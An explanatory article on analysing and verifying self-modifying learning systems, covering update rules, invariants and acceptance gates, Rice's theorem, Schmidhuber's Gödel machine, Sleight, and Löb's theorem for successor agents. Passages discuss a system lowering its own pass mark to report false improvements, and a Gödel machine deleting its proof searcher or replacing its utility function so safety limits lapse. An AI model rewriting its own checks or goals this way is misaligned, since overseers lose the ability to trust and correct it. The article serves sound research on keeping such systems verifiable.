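# Learning procedures written as code that can be analysed, and the limits of verifying self-modifying systems

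## How a learning procedure can be written as code and analysed

A learning system changes with experience by following a procedure called an update rule. For a neural network, the update rule is a training algorithm that adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. For a software agent built on a language model, it may be a program that edits the agent's instructions, stored notes or code. Engineers nearly always write update rules as programs, so people can analyse them before using them. They can prove that a rule never does a certain thing, test it on chosen cases, or bound how often it goes wrong. This is harder when the system can also rewrite its update rule, because proofs about the old rule don't automatically apply to the new one.

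Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, write the relation in one line:

B(t+1) = L(B(t), E(t))

Here B(t) is the part of the system that learning may change, after t rounds, E(t) is the experience from that round, and L is the update rule. B(t+1) is the successor of B(t). B can be almost anything, such as memories, skills, instructions, the code around a model, or the model's weights. In their own system, for coding agents, B is a library of secure-coding principles that the agent reads on every task. L runs the agent on training tasks, traces each security failure to the part of the library that failed, and drafts a revision. It keeps the revision only if new runs produce more secure code without losing too much working code. In 11.5 per cent of later runs with the library, agents reintroduced a type of vulnerability they had already fixed, compared with 26.7 per cent without it.

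### Where the update rule sits

The equation does not specify whether L is part of B. In ordinary machine learning L lies outside B, and nothing the system learns can alter it. For example, gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the formula for that step stays fixed. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, sorts systems by the deepest thing that changes: nothing, a local rule such as a weight, the mechanism that makes the changes, or the criterion used to judge them. Gradient descent with a fixed optimiser changes only local rules. Many optimisers also adjust their steps using running statistics of past gradients, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) classes this as executing the procedure and reserves "recursive" for cases where the improver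 itself is revised.

L can also be fixed but readable, written as source code in a language with exact rules. The system can still change only what it could before, but an analyst or another program can now read L and derive its consequences instead of inferring them from behaviour. Guo and colleagues go a little further and restrict L to a closed set of permitted edits, so they can trace every change in the library to the step that made it.

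Or L can be part of B. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, write this case down for robots. Their improvement procedure Φ has a stage that adapts the harness H (the prompts, tools and control code around the learned models), a stage that trains the models' weights Θ, and a stage that verifies each candidate change. With D for the store of experience, one round is

(Θ(k+1), H(k+1), Φ(k+1)) = Φ(k)(Θ(k), H(k), Φ(k); D(k+1))

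and Φ(k) occurs twice on the right, once as the function and once among its own inputs. *RSI-Env* (2026), an environment for agents that improve themselves, allows a direct comparison. In its Teacher configuration a fixed external agent improves the evolving system. In its Self configuration the evolving system is its own improver, so each successor produces the next update.

Which description fits can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A network trained by an outside program does not modify itself, but a system that includes both the network and the program does, though in Koch's terms only at the local level. Drawing the boundary wider does not make the network itself any more self-modifying. So a claim that a system rewrites its own learning procedure means little until someone lists what is in B.

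Research on continual learning, where a system keeps learning as its data change, typically treats the learning mechanism as fixed or controlled from outside the system. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that once an agent can alter this mechanism, the mechanism itself becomes a subject of safety analysis. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that some existing systems improve how they produce later updates in limited settings, but they find no evidence of reliably accelerating self-improvement. Zhou and colleagues find no robot in the literature that meets their definition.

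### Programs that other programs can read

A system can rewrite L only if L exists in a form that a program can take apart and reassemble. The programming language Lisp supplies that form. McCarthy, in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, the original Lisp paper of 1960, showed how to express Lisp functions as Lisp data, and defined a universal function that takes such an expression and computes its value. In Lisp the instruction "subtract half of x from x" is

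(- x (* 0.5 x))

which is also a list with three members: a minus sign, the symbol x, and a shorter list. A second Lisp program can walk down this list, replace 0.5 by 0.55, and pass the result to the interpreter, which runs it like any other program.

McCarthy (1979), in *History of Lisp*, recalls that he kept the core of the language mathematically neat, partly because he believed this would make proofs of correctness easier. Ordinary mathematical reasoning lets one replace an expression with another of equal value, but this works for programs only to the extent that they avoid side effects (changes to stored state during a run). A program that overwrites its own definition while it runs is an extreme case of a side effect. The form B(t+1) = L(B(t), E(t)) avoids this problem, at least in theory, because L reads the old version as data and returns a new one, so nothing changes during a run.

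The general capacity is called reflection. In her 1987 paper *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, Maes defines it as a system's computation about its own computation, which may thereby affect that computation. She requires a causal connection between the system and its description of itself, which she illustrates with a robot arm. If an outside force moves the arm, the program's stored position changes to match, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. In a reflective system, the stored structures describe the program itself, so editing the description edits the program. Maes divides such a system into an object part, which solves problems in the outside world, and a reflective part, which works on the object part's computation. These parts are also called the object level and the meta level, and an update rule belongs to the meta level.

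The definition allows more than two levels. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1984) describes 3-LISP, a dialect of Lisp in which the program that runs the user's program is written in the same language and can be inspected in the same way. That program needs another to run it, and so on, which in principle creates an infinite tower that the implementation has to make manageable. Maes also considers a different kind of self-description, a set of constraints that the system's behaviour has to meet, such as limits on time or space. The interpreter would then have to determine how to comply, and Maes left open how far this could be built. It is easier to keep the constraints but use them only to reject changes that violate them.

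### From one safe update to all later ones

Proof and testing are two ways to check whether an update violates a constraint. A proof derives a property of the rule from its code and stated assumptions, and it covers every input that meets those assumptions. In some designs, the learning system itself searches for the proof. People make mistakes in long proofs, so some researchers write theirs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean that checks each step. Even then, the formal statement may not match the program that actually runs. Testing needs much less theory and involves running the successor on tasks held out from learning and counting the failures. The result is firm for those tasks but only suggests how the successor will do on others. A statistical bound can make this estimate precise, but it requires assumptions about where future tasks come from. For systems that edit their own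 improvement process, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists held-out evaluation among the requirements, along with regression tests, which check that the successor can still do what its predecessor could, and a way to roll changes back.

If every version needed a fresh analysis, none of this would keep pace with a system that changes often. Mathematical induction removes the need. Choose a property I, the invariant, and suppose that

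1. the first version, B(0), has I; and
2. whenever a version B has I, L(B, E) has it too, for every experience E that could occur.

Then B(1) has I, so B(2) has it, and so does every later version. The proof doesn't require predicting what the system will learn. Nearly all the work is in proving the second condition, and often in finding an I that satisfies it, because a property can be true of every version and still be too weak to prove that the next version has it whenever the current one does.

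The second condition can be met even when L includes a large language model whose proposed code edits nobody can derive in advance. This is done with an acceptance gate. L proposes a candidate, the gate checks it for I, and if the check fails, the system keeps its present version. Either way the next version has I, because the candidate passed or because the old version already had it. L's proposals can be poor or even adversarial, as long as L cannot tamper with the gate. The gate must be correct, along with whatever runs it and stores its verdicts, and these parts together are called the trusted core. For their trusted core, Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that no adversary controls the tests, the recorded feedback or the learning infrastructure, and they never admit a change to the tests as a way of improving a score. Their gate relies on trial runs, so it can accept a bad revision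 by chance, and the risk of this happening at least once grows over many rounds.

### A step size that raises itself

A small example is gradient descent on the error x²/2, which is smallest at x = 0. The slope at x is x, so each update with step size η replaces x with x − ηx, or (1 − η)x. The Lisp expression above is the case η = 0.5. The distance from zero shrinks exactly when 1 − η is between −1 and 1, which means η is between 0 and 2. With η = 1, the first step reaches the minimum. With η between 1 and 2, each step overshoots to the other side but ends closer to zero than it began. With η above 2, each step ends farther away.

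A meta-rule can now be added to adjust η, which starts at 0.5. After each success, meaning a step that brought x closer to zero, the rule raises η by 10 per cent. This is sensible enough, since if small steps work, larger ones may work faster.

| Increases so far | Step size η | The step multiplies x by | Distance from zero after the step (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.0000045 |
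| 14 | 1.90 | −0.90 | 0.0000000027 |
| 15 | 2.09 | −1.09 | 0.0000000030 |

After 14 increases, η is 1.90 and the step still succeeds, which triggers a fifteenth increase, to 2.09. From then on, every step makes the distance about 9 per cent larger. No later step succeeds, so η stays at 2.09 and learning diverges.

Testing is slow to reveal the fault. The first 15 steps all succeed, and by then x's distance from zero is at most three billionths of what it was at the start. x takes roughly 230 more steps to return to its starting distance, so a test that compared the current error with the initial one would pass throughout that time. Reading the meta-rule reveals the fault immediately, because multiplying an η of 1.9 by 1.1 gives 2.09, so "η is below 2" is not an invariant.

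Capping η at 1.9 repairs the rule, so that each update sets η to the smaller of 1.1η and 1.9. Let I be the
statement "η lies between 0.5 and 1.9". The starting value satisfies I, and if the current value does, so does the next, so every version satisfies I. Within that range, 1 − η is at most 0.9 in absolute value, so the distance shrinks by at least 10 per cent at every step.

But suppose the cap is also a number in B, and another rule raises the cap by 10 per cent whenever η has reached it and the step succeeded. The cap goes from 1.9 to 2.09, η rises with it, and learning diverges as before. The proof is still correct for a program with a cap of 1.9, but the system no longer runs that program.

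The threshold of 2 is specific to x²/2, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. For smooth functions in general, the standard condition is a step size below 2 divided by the largest curvature. The function (x² + 1)(x − 1)²(x − 2)² has two minima, with curvature 4 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 2, so descent can settle at x = 1 with any step size below 0.5 but at x = 2 only below 0.2. An invariant that covers both minima would have to use the smaller limit or depend on where x is. *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Ahn, Zhang and Sra) reports that step sizes in machine learning often break the standard condition, yet training still converges, though unsteadily. *Criteria and Bias of Parameterized Linear Regression Under Edge of Stability Regime* (Zhang and Karbasi, 2024) studies the same effect in a simpler setting. Exceeding the limit therefore does not by itself mean that a real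 network will diverge, and a useful invariant would need a better account of how the error behaves.

### When the gate can change

The editable cap is one example of a general gap in the induction, whose second condition covered only one particular L. If L can change, the system's state is the pair of B and L, and the invariant has to cover both. B must have I, and L must preserve I and install only rules that do the same. Because this condition refers to itself, it runs into difficulty with Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

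A rewritable gate is worse than a rewritable L, because a sound gate still stops bad proposals from a bad L, but nothing stops the ones a bad gate lets through. For example, a process that lowers its own pass mark after every failure will record an unbroken run of improvements. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the verification stage cannot be the only judge of changes to itself, because it could come to meet its own standard without improving. They place a second evaluator outside the improvement procedure, with tasks and a scoring criterion that the procedure cannot read, train on or modify. Osmani (2026), in *General Machine Learning*, builds a similar requirement into the definition of learning, under which an improvement counts only if it leaves a protected core of evaluation intact or replaces that core with a certified equivalent.

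A self-modifying system may not need a part that stays fixed permanently. In *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) distinguish systems that write programs from given building blocks, systems that also create new building blocks, and systems that also change the principles by which they do either. They argue that some program controls each change and that the regress of controlling programs ends at some level. They add that more levels make a system more flexible but less stable and harder to analyse. Koch requires only that a criterion stay fixed during each act of evaluation, and allows later changes to alter it. That is probably enough to make a single judgement meaningful, but if the criterion is fixed for only one round, the induction covers only that round. Covering all rounds requires either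 a core that never changes or a proof that each change to the core is safe.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

An acceptance gate has to check programs that nobody has seen yet, and there is a limit to how well any gate can do this. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Behaviour here means what a program computes rather than how its code is written, and a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

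The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Suppose a perfect gate could determine whether any given program computes the capped rule for η. For any program p and input i, we can write a candidate update that runs p on i, discards the result, and then returns the smaller of 1.1η and 1.9. This candidate computes the capped rule if and only if p finishes on i. The gate could therefore be used to determine whether an arbitrary program finishes, which no program can do.

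Some systems that modify themselves can still be verified. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives a correct answer for every program. It does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the argument for the cap, or procedures that work for a sufficiently restricted class of programs. For example, if an update can only set η to a number, the gate can always judge it correctly by comparing the number with 1.9. Where updates need more freedom, designers can require each candidate to include a proof, which a machine can check even if it could not have found it. They can also limit updates to programs with finitely many states, which software can in principle search exhaustively, or build a gate that rejects any update it cannot decide on.

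Such a gate rejects some harmless updates. It might well reject the candidate that runs p first, even when p finishes and the capped value is correct. For an invariant that protects people, rejecting a harmless update is a better error than accepting one that breaks the invariant, but the system loses any benefit the rejected updates would have brought. That loss tends to grow with the range of programs that the designers allow as updates.

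## The Gödel machine and rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite all of its own software, including its update rule and its acceptance gate, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber set out the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and revised it until 2006. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

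### The initial program and its axioms

The machine runs in discrete cycles, numbered from 1 to T, the end of its lifetime. Its whole memory at cycle t is a string of bits, s(t). One part holds inputs from the environment, another holds outputs, and another holds the software, p. The hardware can be any ordinary computer or, as Schmidhuber (2009) allows in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, a recurrent neural network with p as its initial pattern of activity.

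The initial software, p(1), has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver, e(1), acts on the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for a program that would improve p and a proof that it would. The variable switchprog holds the proposed program.

A utility function u defines what counts as an improvement. A typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present cycle to the end of its life:

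u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward in each cycle, and E_μ is the average over the environment's possible reactions, weighted by a probability distribution μ. The machine might know only a set of distributions that contains μ. Since computation takes cycles, u also accounts for the time spent searching for proofs.

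The searcher needs premises before it can prove anything about u, and p(1) contains them as axioms.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes s | Unless the program jumps, the instruction pointer goes up by 1 |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the cost of computing and acting | The input 11 in two particular bits adds 3 to the total reward |
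| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | The environment is an unknown but deterministic program |
| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability, statistics and operations on bit strings | The standard laws of probability |
| Initial state | The contents of s(1), including p(1) | Bits 7 to 9 start as 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for u above |

The initial-state axioms let the proof searcher prove theorems about its own code. A program can contain a full description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions. Programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own source code, and Schmidhuber relies on the same possibility.

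### Why the machine cannot write an invalid proof

The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques. They can read any part of s, but they can change the current proof and switchprog only through six special instructions:

1. get-axiom(n) adds the nth axiom to the proof.
2. apply-rule(k, m, n) applies inference rule k to lines m and n and adds the result. If the rule does not fit those lines, the technique stops.
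3. delete-theorem(m) removes a line to free memory, and later steps can no longer use it.
4. set-switchprog(m, n) copies bits m to n of the technique's working memory into switchprog.
5. check() tests whether the last line is a target theorem, the one kind of statement that permits a rewrite.
6. state2theorem(m, n) reads bits m to n of s and adds a line recording their values at a particular time.

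The proof starts empty, and instructions can add only axioms, correct consequences of earlier lines, and observations of the machine's memory. By induction, every line follows from the axioms and the observations, even if the proof technique is badly written. The searcher can therefore try arbitrary techniques without a separate proof checker. Before the first rewrite, the trusted core consists of the axioms, the code for these instructions and the hardware that runs it.

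Reading memory takes time and can change what is being read. The instruction pointer, for example, moves while the reading code runs. state2theorem therefore first checks whether the chosen bits will stay the same during the reading, and otherwise adds nothing. It also lets the machine use the results of its own computations as facts, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find its output.

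### The target theorem

A target theorem has the form

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The variable switchbit is a single bit that starts at 0, and ⊕ means that the bit in s(t₁) takes the value shown. If the bit is 1, the machine hands control to switchprog just after time t₁. If it is 0, p keeps running as before and searching for other rewrites. The theorem therefore means that switching at t₁ has higher expected utility than continuing the search. t₁ must be in the future because checking takes time, and check() exits without switching if too little time remains. No other instruction can set switchbit or start switchprog.

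For example, suppose a machine lives for 1,000 cycles and its solver earns 1 point per cycle. At cycle 100 the searcher proposes program A, which earns 2 points per cycle. If the search continues, it will find only one other program, B, which earns 3. The table gives the total reward after cycle 100, ignoring the time spent searching and switching.

| Choice at cycle 100 | If the search finds B at cycle 300 | If the search finds B at cycle 700 |
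|---|---|---|
| Keep the old solver and continue searching | 2,300 | 1,500 |
| Switch to A and delete the searcher | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Switch to A and keep the searcher | 2,500 | 2,100 |

If the search would find B at cycle 300, installing A and deleting the searcher is worse than waiting, so the target theorem for that rewrite is false. Installing A and keeping the searcher is better than waiting in both columns.

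Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem generalises this comparison. It assumes that u can be stated formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never prove both a statement and its negation. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, running the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

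In the proof, the machine has exactly two options at t₁, which are to run the present switchprog or keep searching. The utility of searching already accounts for every program that the searcher would later find and run, possibly infinitely many. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that none of these programs makes waiting the better choice, since otherwise the inequality would be false and the searcher could not have proved it. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine changes as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse.

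The same reasoning covers changes to the machine's ability to change itself. In the table, keeping the searcher is worth more because the searcher later finds B. The value of the first rewrite includes the value of the second, which it makes possible. A faster searcher, or a better method of improving searchers, enters the sum through its effect on later reward. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the meta levels into one, because no level needs its own criterion. Whether the machine can trust what a rewritten searcher proves is a separate problem, which Löb's theorem makes difficult.

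A target theorem only compares expected totals over the rest of the machine's life, so unlike an invariant, it does not require any particular property to survive. Schmidhuber notes that in an environment where repeating one action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It may also replace its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. A safety limit would last only if u penalized breaking it by more than the machine could gain.

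### What the optimality theorem leaves open

Axioms can be consistent and still wrong about the machine, for instance if they describe a chip as adding correctly when it fails on some inputs. The searcher could then prove that a rewrite is useful when it isn't. A real machine therefore also needs soundness, meaning that the axioms are true of its hardware and environment. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors and proposes a probabilistic version in which each theorem holds only with a stated probability. Those probabilities would still depend on a correct model of the errors.

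The theorem also takes the utility function u as given. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a poor program. The proofs cannot reveal the mistake because they define improvement in terms of u.

Optimality also depends on the initial searcher, as Schmidhuber acknowledges. Suppose the search in the example would find B only at cycle 700. The machine can then install A and delete the searcher, for a total of 1,800, although installing A and keeping the searcher would bring 2,100. The target theorem is true because this searcher would never have proposed the better version. If it had been about to propose that version at cycle 101, waiting would have been worth nearly 2,100 and the theorem would have been false. A weak searcher therefore lets worse rewrites pass by lowering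 the value of waiting. "Globally optimal" means better than anything this searcher would go on to achieve, which may be well short of the best possible program.

### How long the first proof might take

Schmidhuber supplies an initial search method called bias-optimal proof search. It starts with a probability P(w) for each proof technique w, based on a guess about which techniques are likely to succeed. If techniques are built from K possible instructions, one that is l instructions long can have the probability K^(−l), so shorter techniques get more time. The search runs in phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i it runs every technique with P(w) of at least 2^(−i) for up to 2^i × P(w) steps, then undoes each technique's effects on working memory.

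Each phase doubles the time for techniques already in the search and adds others that are half as probable. A technique with probability 1/2 gets 1 step in the first phase, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. One with probability 1/4 starts in the second phase with 1 step and gets 2 in the third.

A search is bias-optimal if, for any total time, it solves every problem that some candidate can solve within its share of that time, where the share is set by the candidate's probability. A candidate with probability 1/100, for example, must be able to run for a hundredth of the total. Schmidhuber's method comes close to this standard. He proves that if some fast technique w can prove theorems of difficulty k in at most f(k) steps, the search needs O(f(k)) steps, which means at most a constant multiple of f(k). The constant is about 1/P(w), where P(w) is the probability of w, so it does not grow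 with the difficulty of the theorem.

This factor can still be enormous. With 16 possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of 16^(−20), so the factor is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. If that technique needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the guaranteed upper limit is about 1.2 × 10²⁷ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would take about 38 billion years to run that many.

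Schmidhuber answers that the machine can improve its own search. Earlier methods by Marcus Hutter also search through proofs, but their search code is fixed, so they can never remove constant factors that Schmidhuber puts at far above 10^1000. A Gödel machine can remove such a factor once it has proved that doing so is useful. But the original search has to find the first such proof with that factor still in place.

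The machine may find later proofs faster. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004), also by Schmidhuber, describes a search that stores successful programs and reuses them on new problems. If the first rewrite leaves p intact, the machine can use this method and spend half its search time on techniques that build on the latest success. It could also start with useful theorems as extra axioms, so it wouldn't have to prove them. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems to choose.

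Neither optimality result guarantees that the machine will find a useful proof, or sets a time limit for finding one. Until it finds one, the machine runs e(1) on the processing time left over from the search. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber give the example of a search that uses 50 per cent of the time, and point out that a computer twice as fast would make up for the loss.

### Changes the machine can and cannot prove useful

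Some improvements are easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine of the proof searcher. Suppose the rewrite takes 1,000 cycles and the subroutine would otherwise use another million. Halving that saves 500,000 cycles. If nothing else changes, the new searcher tries the same candidates in the same order, but sooner, so the machine can compare the two futures in a proof without calculating the utility of either.

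A deadline can make a limited change easier to justify with a proof than a complete one. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine controlling an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The machine has no time to find the best route to the supermarket. It only has to prove that leaving now is at least as good as staying, and it can plan the details on the way.

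Michael Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, objects that assuming such a searcher "almost feels like cheating". He reasons that if a Gödel machine would amount to general intelligence, building one must be as hard as building general intelligence, and the hard part is the searcher. Schmidhuber's speed example answers part of this, since the searcher only has to show which of two utilities is higher. That is much harder when a rewrite changes the problem solver or the order of the search, because the proof must then put an upper bound on how much the machine could gain from everything the old searcher might still find.

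Other useful changes have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with basic arithmetic and a mechanically checkable list of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable. A target theorem can be one of these statements, in which case the machine will not make the improvement even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem. He is less worried about Rice's theorem, because it concerns infinite domains and a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events. Even when a proof exists, a real machine may not have enough time or memory to find it.

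Schmidhuber plays down these losses by arguing that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. This is only partly convincing, because engineers often adopt changes that worked in trials without a proof that they will keep working. Step sizes above the standard limit for gradient descent are one example. A Gödel machine could use trials too, since state2theorem turns their results into lines of a proof. But to infer future reward from past results, it would need environment axioms that link the two, and its designers would have to supply them.

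Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm relied directly on trials. It let a learner modify the way it modified itself, and periodically undid changes that had not been followed by faster reward over the learner's life. Schmidhuber considers it much less powerful in theory than the Gödel machine, but learners that used it solved a complex task in a partly observable environment.

### Sleight and the attempt to build a Gödel machine

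Steunebrink and Schmidhuber knew of no full implementation of the Gödel machine before their own attempt. In their 2011 paper in *Artificial General Intelligence*, they list three difficulties with the original specification. A sum of rewards over future time steps is awkward to program, the target theorem does not specify how switchbit relates to switchprog, and it is unclear how s should encode the environment, the rewards and the machine's lifetime.

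They use continuations to deal with all three. A continuation is an explicit representation of what a program will do next, and it expands only as far as the program's future is already settled. Their target theorem compares two of them:

u(s, {wait until t; switchprog()}) > u(s, {scheduler()})

The scheduler divides processing time between the solver and the searcher, so the right-hand side represents carrying on as usual. Both sides use the utility function of the machine doing the evaluating. If they used the one stored in the state under evaluation, a candidate could pass by supplying its own utility function. The searcher can start from a candidate and run both continuations on a copy of the machine's state until it can settle the inequality, or it can generate theorems until one matches. It can also combine these methods, which is why the paper describes a family of implementations.

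The platform for this work was Sleight, which Steunebrink described in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Sleight translates programs from Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, into code for a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Programs can read and change the virtual machine's registers, which hold all variables and the list of procedures still waiting to finish. Because Sleight stores all code in variables, a program can also edit its own source while it runs. A process can disable itself this way but cannot crash the virtual machine, which in practice serves as a trusted core.

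Sleight replaces the reflective tower of 3-Lisp, in which every interpreter runs inside another. Smith (1984) defined 3-Lisp on top of a simpler dialect, 2-Lisp, as an example of a general design for reflective languages. Steunebrink objected that if there is always another level to inspect, the rules for what the machine does at each step become circular or have no foundation. This matters for a Gödel machine, which must state those rules as axioms.

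He therefore used one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, called a metacontinuation. When a program needs to inspect the level that runs it, the interpreter takes a saved state off the stack and continues from there. To go back down, it puts the current state onto the stack. This gives the effect of an infinite tower without any nesting, and Steunebrink called it a "reflective bungalow". The earlier languages Brown and Blond used the same technique.

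His own extension lets programs choose precisely when to inspect running code. Sleight divides execution into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave about 50 million opportunities to interrupt per second. By default the inspected process stops, but a program can also resume it at once and observe it as it changes. A program that monitors itself this way alters what it is monitoring, which violates the usual assumption in automated reasoning that the data do not change.

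By 2013 Steunebrink regarded inspecting and modifying running code as a solved problem. He and Schmidhuber had published a second paper, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, in 2012, but he still described the implementation as ongoing work. He was encoding Sleight's operational semantics, the exact rules for how its instructions take effect, inside a program that Sleight itself would run. Without that encoding, a prover has no hardware axioms to work from. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle, and did not yet know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover and had limited resources.

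Steunebrink was not very optimistic that anyone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait. He expected people would have to spend a lot of time interacting with such systems, test them occasionally, as schools test children, and correct them where necessary. He was also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) later described Holon, which reasons about whether a desired property of a system's parts carries over to the whole, though it is not a Gödel machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding agent that rewrites its own code, is named after Schmidhuber's idea but uses a test instead of a proof.

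## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

An agent that acts only on proof has trouble approving a successor that works the same way, because it has to trust the successor's proofs without seeing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They call an agent "tiling" if its decision system approves building highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats from version to version like tiles on a floor.

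The parent can't avoid the problem by predicting everything its successor will do, because a parent that could do so would gain little from building a better chooser. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, want an agent to reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent than it is. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff a requirement called the Vingean Principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, results about trust must allow for a successor whose actions the parent cannot predict, so the trust has to come from general facts about how the successor decides.

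### What the parent has to prove

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) models an agent with a fallback, which is a default action for each observation, and a suggester, an untrusted program that looks for something better. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The proof is in a formal theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the fallback. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, however bad the suggester is.

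Now suppose the suggested action is to build a successor with the same architecture. The suggester can justify this by proving three things in T:

1. Building the successor is worth the average of what its actions will achieve, weighted by the probability of each observation it might make.
2. If the successor always took its own fallback actions, that average would be at least as high as the value of the parent's fallback.
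3. For every observation, the action the successor actually takes is at least as good as its fallback.

For example, suppose the parent's fallback is worth 0.5. The successor will make one of two equally likely observations, and its fallback actions are worth 0.4 after one and 0.6 after the other. Their average is 0.5, so the second condition holds. If the successor departs from these actions only for something at least as good, building it is worth at least 0.5, and the parent can go ahead. (The full model adds a term for the chance that the successor breaks down or outside events interfere with it.)

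None of this depends on what the utility function rewards. In an interview with Creighton (2019), *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, similarly says that what counts as safe depends on the values of a system's users, but that researchers can mostly set that question aside when they work on technical problems like this one.

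The first two conditions are about the world. The third is about the successor, but the parent can't prove it just by reading the successor's code. From the code, the parent can prove that after any observation the successor either takes its fallback or has a proof in T that its action is at least as good. If the successor takes the fallback, the third condition holds. If it has a proof, the parent can prove only that the proof exists. To conclude that the action is at least as good, the parent needs the principle "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for every statement φ of this kind. The designers relied on this principle when they judged the parent safe, but the parent can't prove it.

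Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, uses a simpler case to show how odd the situation is. A machine M may act only after it has verified a statement A. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same formal system and reports when it has proved A. M knows how the assistant reasons, yet it can't act on the report. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. M can't rely on its own future proofs either. It may have a short proof that a proof of A exists, but still be unable to act because the proof of A itself is too long to write out.

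### Löb's theorem and its proof

Martin Löb published the theorem behind this difficulty in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ", which T can express as a statement about numbers because one can encode proofs as numbers. For any theory T that includes basic arithmetic and has a mechanically checkable list of axioms, the theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof needs three facts about provability. Necessitation is the fact that whenever T proves A, it also proves □A, the statement that T proves A. Distribution means that T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and introspection means that T proves □A → □□A. The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself, which Gödel's methods supply. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the derivation line by line, and it runs roughly as follows.

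1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Let ψ be the sentence "if T proves this sentence, then φ". T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ.
3. By necessitation and distribution, T proves □ψ → □(□ψ → φ).
4. By distribution again, T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
5. By introspection, T proves □ψ → □□ψ.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give □ψ → □φ.
7. The assumption in step 1 turns this into □ψ → φ.
8. By step 2, that statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
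9. By necessitation, T proves □ψ.
10. Steps 7 and 9 give φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that T does not prove 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A theory that proved □φ → φ for every sentence φ, and so its own soundness, would prove every sentence.

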